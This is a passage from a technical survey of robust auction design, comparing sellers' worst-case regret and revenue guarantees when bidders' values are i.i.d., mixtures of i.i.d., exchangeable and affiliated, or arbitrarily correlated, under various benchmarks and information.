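Zhang (2022), in *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors*, finds the same worst distribution for a seller with a much wider choice of mechanisms. Zhang requires only that each bidder have a message that guarantees no loss, whatever the others do, and judges each mechanism by its worst equilibrium. Zhang also allows bidders to have different ceilings. The worst distribution then makes the bidder with the highest ceiling the strong one, because regret grows in proportion to the ceiling.

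Side bets like Myerson's would not help the seller here, because the strong bidder believes the others' values are 0 whatever his own value is.

Randomly shuffling the bidders' names turns the bad asymmetric distribution into the bad exchangeable one. A second-price auction treats all bidders alike, so its regret doesn't change. But the shuffled values are no longer affiliated, because (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are now both possible and (0.5, 0.5) is not.

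Requiring both properties rules this out. Exchangeability gives every bidder the same chance of being the strong one, and affiliation then forces two bidders to be strong together often enough to restore some competition. In the lemma's notation, u₁² ≤ u₀u₂, so if lists with exactly one high bidder have positive probability, lists with two must as well.

### The cost of the wrong assumption

A seller who designs her auction for positively dependent, symmetric bidders takes a risk if they turn out not to be. In a second-price auction, the worst distribution that is only exchangeable, or only affiliated, causes as much regret as the worst single list of values. A fixed list is trivially affiliated, and a shuffled list is exchangeable. For two bidders, the worst-case regrets are:

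| Second-price auction | Mixtures, or exchangeable and affiliated values | Only exchangeable, or only affiliated |
|---|---|---|
| Best random reserve for two i.i.d. bidders (0.203 to 1) | 0.324 | 0.475 |
| Best random reserve for one buyer (1/e to 1) | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Reserve of 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| Reserve of 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| No reserve | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The seller who trusts both properties saves 0.044 compared with the cautious seller in the second row, but loses 0.107 more if there is only one serious bidder. Both the saving and the possible loss grow with the number of bidders, because the best reserve for i.i.d. values is lower with more bidders. In the limit of many bidders, the saving is 0.086, but the regret of the auction designed for i.i.d. values is about 0.61 if one bidder has value 1 and the others have 0.

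The cautious reserve never does better than 0.368 in its worst case, even if the values are i.i.d., because the adversary can set every bidder's value to exactly 1/e, and then nobody buys.

### One condition for both classes

Anunrojwong and colleagues prove their results for mixtures and for affiliated values separately. A short argument that is not in their paper shows that mixtures satisfy the same lemma. Given the hidden state G, the probability that k particular bidders all have values of at most p is G(p)ᵏ. Writing X for the random number G(p), we have

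Hₙ(p) = E[Xⁿ] and Hₙ₋₁(p) = E[Xⁿ⁻¹].

For a non-negative random variable X, (E[Xᵏ])^(1/k) never falls as k rises (Lyapunov's inequality). Comparing k = n − 1 with k = n gives the lemma. The lemma follows from Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), applied to y^(n/(n − 1)) with y = Xⁿ⁻¹.

One condition on the highest value therefore covers both classes. If an exchangeable distribution satisfies this condition, its values can be replaced by independent draws from G = Hₙ^(1/n) as before, so the best random reserve for i.i.d. values limits the regret to the same level. Aradillas-López and colleagues' lower limit on the chance that a timber tract goes unsold is the same inequality, rearranged to start from the distribution of the second-highest value.

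Some distributions outside both classes also satisfy the condition. In the earlier example, three bidders have values of 0 or 1, the number of ones is always 0 or 2, and the four possible lists are equally likely. These values are neither a mixture of i.i.d. values nor affiliated. But H₃ and H₂ are both 1/4 at every p below 1, and (1/4)^(1/3) = 0.63 is more than (1/4)^(1/2) = 0.5, so the condition holds. No list has exactly one bidder with value 1, so an auction without a reserve has no regret.

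If the number of ones is always 1 or 3 instead, H₃ is 0 and H₂ is still 1/4, so the condition fails. The auction without a reserve then has a regret of 3/4, compared with at most 4/9 for three i.i.d. bidders.

The condition also holds under further mixing. If a hidden state selects one of several exchangeable, affiliated distributions, the resulting values may be neither affiliated nor a mixture of i.i.d. values, but they still satisfy the condition because y^((n − 1)/n) is concave.

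With two bidders, the condition reduces to

P(both values ≤ p) ≥ P(one bidder's value ≤ p)².

This condition is positive quadrant dependence with the same threshold for both bidders, so any exchangeable pair with positive quadrant dependence satisfies it. Affiliation is therefore much stronger than the seller needs. The pair of bidders in which one always has value 0 and the other value 1 violates the condition, since the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4.

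With three bidders, a condition this weak is no longer enough, and neither is association. Suppose all three values are 0 with probability 0.26, all three are 1 with probability 0.26, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is 1 with probability 0.48. Any two increasing functions of these values have non-negative covariance, so the values are associated as well as exchangeable. But H₃^(1/3) = 0.26^(1/3) = 0.638 is less than H₂^(1/2) = 0.42^(1/2) = 0.648. Without a reserve, the seller's regret is 0.48, more than the maximum of 4/9 for three bidders with i.i.d. or affiliated, exchangeable values.

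## Other benchmarks and other information, 2022 to 2026

If the seller knows only an upper bound on values and measures her loss against the expected highest value, mixtures of i.i.d. values, and values that are both exchangeable and affiliated, are no worse for her than i.i.d. values. Papers published since 2022 change the benchmark or give the seller more information, and in some of these settings dependence matters.

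### What a seller who knows the distribution could earn

Hartline generally uses the second-best benchmark, the most revenue a seller who knows only the distribution can earn, because it isolates the revenue lost by not knowing that distribution. This benchmark never exceeds the expected highest value, so using it instead cannot raise regret.

Anunrojwong and colleagues show that if Nature may choose any joint distribution, the minimax regret is 1/e whether the benchmark is first-best revenue or the best revenue of a seller who knows the distribution. First-best regret under a distribution is an average over lists of values, so some single list causes at least as much regret, and Nature can choose that list with certainty. A seller who knew the distribution would then know the list and could charge its highest value, so the two benchmarks are equal.

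The same reasoning works if the distribution only has to be affiliated or only exchangeable. A fixed list of values is affiliated, and a shuffled one is exchangeable. A seller who knows the shuffled list but not its order can collect the highest value by setting it as her reserve.

With i.i.d. values the benchmark does matter, and the saddle-point method fails. If a single distribution F were Nature's half of a saddle point, the seller's best response would be the optimal auction for F. That auction has no regret against the second-best benchmark, so the minimax regret would be 0. But the following argument by Anunrojwong and colleagues shows that the minimax regret is positive.

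Nature draws r from the equal-revenue distribution that is worst for a seller with one buyer. It then independently gives each of the n bidders the value r with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. A seller who knows r charges r and collects it whenever at least one bidder has that value. A seller who doesn't know r may still collect it when two or more bidders have it. When exactly one does, she faces the one-buyer problem and loses at least 1/e on average. Exactly one bidder has the value r with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/e, so her regret is at least e⁻², or about 0.135, for every n.

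With two bidders, the minimax regret is at least 1/2 × 1/e = 0.184 and strictly below the first-best figure of 0.324. It is strictly below because only the equal-revenue distribution raises the best random reserve's first-best regret to that level, and a seller who knew that distribution would earn no more than the auction does.

The worst-case argument relies on distributions with a gap between 0 and r, whose marginal revenue does not rise steadily with the value. Anunrojwong and colleagues note, drawing on Bulow and Klemperer, that if marginal revenue must rise, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least (n − 1)/n of the second-best benchmark. Regret is then at most 1/n and goes to zero as the number of bidders grows. The same assumption did not help the seller at all against the first-best benchmark.

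### Mixtures against the second-best benchmark

When values are dependent, the second-best benchmark depends on which mechanisms the informed seller may use. If she may use only dominant-strategy mechanisms, mixtures of i.i.d. values still give the adversary no extra power. The derivation is short but is not in the paper by Anunrojwong and colleagues.

Let Best(F) be the most that a dominant-strategy mechanism can earn under F, and let F be a mixture with states G. Any fixed mechanism earns under F the average of what it earns in the states, and in each state it earns at most Best(G). So

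Best(F) ≤ ∫ Best(G) dμ(G).

Subtracting the actual seller's revenue from both sides shows that her regret under F is at most the average of her regrets in the states, so her regret in at least one state is at least as high as under F.

This requires that the informed seller have the same mechanisms available under every distribution and that Nature be free to choose any single state with certainty. The first requirement holds here because the dominant-strategy conditions apply to each list of values separately.

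Mixing can even hurt Nature, because it lowers the benchmark. Suppose each of two bidders independently has value r with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, where r is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. A seller who knows r earns 0.5625 on average. A seller who knows only the mixture earns at most 0.4375, because she must set a price without knowing r when only one bidder has a positive value.

It is an open question whether the equality with i.i.d. values holds for exchangeable, affiliated values. The earlier replacement argument doesn't prove it, because replacing the dependent values with independent ones that have the same distribution of the highest value preserves the first-best benchmark but can lower the second-best one. For example, if two bidders always share one value, uniform between 0 and 1, an informed seller earns all of it, or 1/2 on average. If their values are instead independent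 and the higher one is uniform between 0 and 1, she earns at most 0.265 on average.

### Side bets in the benchmark

If the informed seller can also use side bets like Myerson's, even a small amount of correlation between values can raise the benchmark to the whole surplus, which brings regret back up to the first-best level. Side bets don't raise the benchmark when values are independent. This derivation isn't in the paper either.

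Start with any i.i.d. distribution that has finitely many possible values, and write g(v) for the probability of v. Multiply the probability of each list by

exp(ε Σ vᵢvⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of bidders and ε is a small positive number, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The new values are affiliated. For any lists v and w, the sum of products for v ∧ w plus the sum for v ∨ w is at least the sum for v plus the sum for w, which gives the affiliation inequality.

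They are also a mixture of i.i.d. values. The sum over pairs equals half of (v₁ + … + vₙ)² minus half of the sum of the squares. For a standard normal variable Z, moreover,

exp(εs²/2) = E[exp(√ε Z s)].

With s = v₁ + … + vₙ, the probability of a list of values is an average over Z of products with one factor per bidder, g(vᵢ) exp(√ε Z vᵢ − εvᵢ²/2). So Z is the hidden state, and rescaling the factors into probability distributions changes its weights slightly.

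Finally, the seller can extract the whole surplus. A bidder with value x multiplies the weight of each list of rivals' values by exp(εxs), where s is now the rivals' total. Exponentials with different x are linearly independent here because s always takes at least as many values as x does. This linear independence is Cremer and McLean's condition.

As ε shrinks, the probabilities approach those of the original i.i.d. distribution, and the revenue of any dominant-strategy auction approaches its revenue under that distribution. The benchmark is still the expected highest value, so the seller's regret comes arbitrarily close to her first-best regret under the i.i.d. distribution.

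We can start with finitely many values without loss of generality. Suppose we take k draws from any distribution, write each on a card, and have each bidder draw a card with replacement. If k is large, the bidders almost never draw the same card, so some set of k cards causes almost as much regret as the original distribution.

Against this benchmark, both kinds of positive dependence thus have the first-best minimax regret, while i.i.d. values have less. For two bidders the results are:

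| Class | Expected highest value | Best dominant-strategy revenue | Best revenue with side bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | 0.324 | 0.184 or more, but below 0.324 | same as without side bets |
| Mixtures of i.i.d. | 0.324 | same as i.i.d. | 0.324 |
| Exchangeable and affiliated | 0.324 | at least i.i.d., at most 0.324 | 0.324 |
| Only exchangeable, or only affiliated | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

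The increase in the last column requires risk-neutral bidders who know the joint distribution and can bear losses that grow without limit as ε shrinks. The actual seller is not allowed to impose any losses. Her revenue hardly changes, so the increase comes almost entirely from the benchmark. The same jump at independence occurs in Myerson's example.

### A known lowest value

In their paper on support information, Anunrojwong and colleagues assume the seller knows that values lie between a and b, and return to the first-best benchmark. With two bidders, knowing the lower limit doesn't help the seller if a is below 0.203b, because the worst distribution has no values below 0.203b anyway. If a is above about 0.316b, the optimal mechanism is what they call a pooling auction instead of a second-price auction. Between these two thresholds, the seller randomises between the two kinds of auction.

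A pooling auction has a threshold τ. If the highest bid reaches τ, the highest bidder wins. Otherwise the seller gives the object to a random bidder at price a. If two or more bids reach τ, the winner pays the second-highest bid. If only one does, he pays

[(n − 1)τ + a]/n.

The price is below τ because a bidder with value τ could instead bid lower and have a 1/n chance of buying at a. At this price he gains (τ − a)/n either way.

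Suppose two bidders' values lie between 3 and 4. The revenues from three auctions are:

| Bids | No reserve | Reserve of 3.5 | Pooling with threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 and 3.2 | 3.20 | 0 | 3.00 |
| 3.9 and 3.1 | 3.10 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| 3.9 and 3.7 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |

Compared with no reserve, the reserve gains 0.40 in the second row but loses 3.20 in the first. Pooling gains 0.15 and loses 0.20 in the same rows. When the possible values are close together, a reserve can gain little but loses a lot if the object goes unsold.

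When a is at least two-thirds of b, the best second-price auction for two bidders has no reserve, and its worst-case regret is 0.5(b − a). The best random threshold for pooling lowers this regret to 0.432(b − a). With three bidders and a at least 0.6b, the corresponding regrets are 0.444(b − a) and 0.368(b − a).

The mechanism that maximizes the guaranteed ratio of revenue to the expected highest value also always pools to some extent. If two bidders' values can vary by a factor of ten, it guarantees 40% of the expected highest value, compared with 30% for one bidder. If values can vary by a factor of two, the guarantees are 75% for two bidders and 59% for one.

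If a seller prefers to sell only to a highest bidder, her best auction above the 0.203 threshold has a random reserve that she waives whenever all the losing bids equal *a*. In the ratio comparison, this auction does only slightly better than an ordinary second-price auction with a random reserve. Pooling does better than both, and its advantage grows with the number of bidders.

The seller pools because she does not know which distribution she faces, not because values are irregular. The worst distributions have marginal revenue that never falls as the value rises, and a seller who knew she faced any one of them would not need to pool.

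Anunrojwong and colleagues state that the same mechanisms and worst cases carry over to mixtures, exchangeable and affiliated values, and i.i.d. values with rising marginal revenue. The reasons are the same as without a lower limit. For mixtures, regret is still an average over states. For exchangeable, affiliated values, a pooling auction's revenue depends only on the two highest bids and never falls when the second-highest rises, so replacing the values with independent ones cannot help the seller.

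### Known averages of the highest or second-highest value

A seller who has run second-price auctions without a reserve can estimate the expected highest value by averaging past highest bids, or the expected second-highest value by averaging past prices. With either estimate, she can seek a revenue guarantee instead of low regret. Bachrach and colleagues found the best guarantee given each estimate, both for i.i.d. values and for arbitrary joint distributions.

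If the seller knows that the second-highest value has mean η, dependence between values doesn't change her guarantee. A second-price auction without a reserve earns exactly η under every distribution with this property. No mechanism earns more than η when values are drawn independently from the equal-revenue distribution that starts at a = 1 − (1 − η)^(1/n). For two bidders and η = 0.36, a is 0.2. Since i.i.d. values belong to every class, the guarantee is η in all of them. Any use of a positive reserve lowers it.

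If she knows instead that the highest value averages μ, dependence does matter. With i.i.d. values, the worst distribution is the equal-revenue distribution whose starting point a makes the expected highest value equal to μ, and the best guarantee is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. A second-price auction achieves it with a random reserve whose distribution function on [a, 1] is

λ (x/(x − a))ⁿ⁻¹ ∫ ((t − a)/t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt/t (from a to x),

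where λ makes the function equal 1 at x = 1.

With arbitrary dependence, Nature can give all but one bidder a value of 0 and draw the remaining value from an equal-revenue distribution. The guarantee is then the number a that solves a(1 − ln a) = μ, whatever the number of bidders. The reserve that achieves it has density 1/(x ln(1/a)) on [a, 1]. A seller who collects at least her reserve whenever the object sells earns at least

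∫ P(v⁽¹⁾ ≥ x) dx / ln(1/a) (from a to 1) ≥ (μ − a)/ln(1/a) = a.

For two bidders and μ = 1/2 the guarantees are:

| Mechanism | i.i.d. values | Any joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.086 | 0 |
| Best random reserve | 0.210 | 0.187 |

Adding i.i.d. bidders without limit, while the highest value still averages 1/2, raises the 0.210 only to about 0.235.

Bachrach and colleagues don't treat mixtures or affiliated values, but both have the i.i.d. guarantee. Their proof implies a stronger inequality than the guarantee itself. Under every i.i.d. distribution, including those in which the highest value does not average μ, the auction earns at least

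R + λ(E[v⁽¹⁾] − μ),

where R is the guarantee. If the states of a mixture have different expected highest values that average out to μ, the second term averages to 0 and the mixture leaves the seller at least R. For exchangeable, affiliated values, replacing them with independent ones keeps the distribution of the highest value, and so also μ, and can only lower revenue.

No other kind of mechanism has a better guarantee than these second-price auctions, as long as each bidder has some message that protects him from losses. Side bets do not help a seller who must prepare for the worst correlation, because in the worst distributions either only one bidder is active or the values are independent.

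With i.i.d. values, a seller may know both averages. Suppose again that there are two bidders and μ = 1/2. If η is above 0.210, she should set no reserve, which guarantees her η. If η is lower, she should use a random reserve. For η = 0.15, the formulas give a guarantee of about 0.218, compared with 0.15 without a reserve. Under the worst distribution in this case, some bidders have a value of 0, so a strong bidder often has no competitor.

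### A known distribution of the highest value

The seller may know the whole distribution of the highest value. She can learn it by posting different prices over time, since the object sells exactly when the highest value reaches the price. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, assume that values are independent but may have different marginal distributions. They prove that the best guarantee comes from posting the price p that maximises p × P(v⁽¹⁾ ≥ p).

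This price, p, earns the same revenue under every distribution that fits the seller's information. In one of these distributions, one bidder's value has the known distribution and everyone else's value is 0. Under that distribution, no dominant-strategy mechanism earns more than the best price. The result also holds when values are arbitrarily correlated. A second-price auction with reserve p has the same guarantee and may earn more in other cases.

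A seller can guarantee more revenue if she knows that values are symmetric and positively dependent. Suppose the highest of two values has distribution function v², as it would if both were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best posted price is 0.577 and earns 0.385. If the seller also knows that the values are either a mixture of i.i.d. values or exchangeable and affiliated, she can guarantee 5/12, or 0.417, with a reserve of 1/2. This is because, by the lemma on highest values, the second-highest value is at least as high, in distribution, as it would be for independent uniform values.

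If the seller knows the distribution of the second-highest value instead, allowing positive dependence lowers the revenue she can guarantee. Suppose it is the distribution that two independent uniform values on [0, 1] would give. Tang and Wang show that, among independent values with possibly different marginals, the highest value is lowest when the values are i.i.d., so a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 guarantees expected revenue of 5/12. Under positive dependence, the two values may always be equal. Their common value then averages 1/3, and no mechanism can earn more than that on average. A second-price auction without a reserve has expected revenue of 1/3 under any dependence, so it has the best guarantee.

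### Revenue instead of regret

Positive dependence can also lower revenue when the seller knows the marginal distributions. In the earlier example with two bidders and values of 0 or 1, a reserve of 1 earns 3/4 if the values are independent and 1/2 if they are always equal. Regret is 0 in both cases, because the object goes unsold only when both values are 0, and then no seller could have earned anything from it. Regret doesn't include the lost income, which would matter to a seller who needs the money.

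The effect depends on the reserve. With two bidders and a fixed reserve p, let Δ(x) be the increase in the probability that both values are at most x when they become dependent and the marginals stay the same. Expected revenue changes by

∫ Δ(x) dx (from p to 1) − pΔ(p).

The integral is the gain from closer competition above the reserve, and pΔ(p) is the loss from failing to sell more often. In the example with values of 0 and 1, changing the values from independent to always equal makes Δ equal to 1/4 everywhere below 1. Revenue therefore changes by (1 − 2p)/4, which is positive for reserves below 1/2 and negative for reserves above 1/2. With uniform marginals and a reserve of 1/2, the same change cuts revenue from 0.417 to 0.375 and regret from 0.25 to 0.125.

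Regret includes the loss from leaving a valuable object unsold. Suppose each bidder's value is just under 0.8 or exactly 1, with equal chance, and the reserve is 0.8. If the values are independent, revenue is 0.65 and regret is about 0.30. If the values are always equal, revenue is 0.50 and regret is about 0.40.

This example also shows how the mixture argument can fail when the seller knows the mean. Each value averages 0.9. The always-equal values are a mixture of two states, one in which every value is just under 0.8 and one in which every value is 1. If Nature could choose the first state for certain, the seller would have no revenue and a regret of almost 0.8. But the mean in that state is below 0.9, so Nature can use it only as part of a mixture. No i.i.d. distribution with mean 0.9 gives this auction less than 0.65 in revenue or more than 0.30 in regret, so mixing makes Nature strictly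 stronger. He and Li's worst mixtures with known marginals work in the same way.

The damage depends on the auction, however. Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen (2022), in *Distributional Robustness*, found that a second-price auction with a random reserve achieves the best revenue guarantee for two i.i.d. bidders with a known mean. Zhang (2022), in *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions*, allowed a much wider range of mechanisms and arrived at the same kind of auction for two bidders who see independent signals about values of 0 or 1. For a mean of 1/2, the guarantee is 0.339, compared with 0.318 from Che's formula for arbitrary dependence. One version of the auction sets no reserve 48% of the time and otherwise draws a reserve between 0.187 and 1.

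Mixtures of i.i.d. distributions cannot lower this auction's guarantee. Under every i.i.d. distribution, the auction earns at least 0.339 plus 0.97 times the difference between the actual mean and 1/2, an inequality like the one for a known expected highest value. Averaging over states removes the second term because the means average to 1/2. Exchangeable, affiliated pairs of values cannot lower the guarantee either, because the reserve is spread so widely that, at every price level, the gain from closer competition is at least as large as the loss from unsold objects.

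Bachrach and Talgam-Cohen found the best random reserve for a second-price auction with three or more bidders when the seller knows the mean of their i.i.d. values. Other mechanisms earn more than this auction against the distribution that is worst for it.
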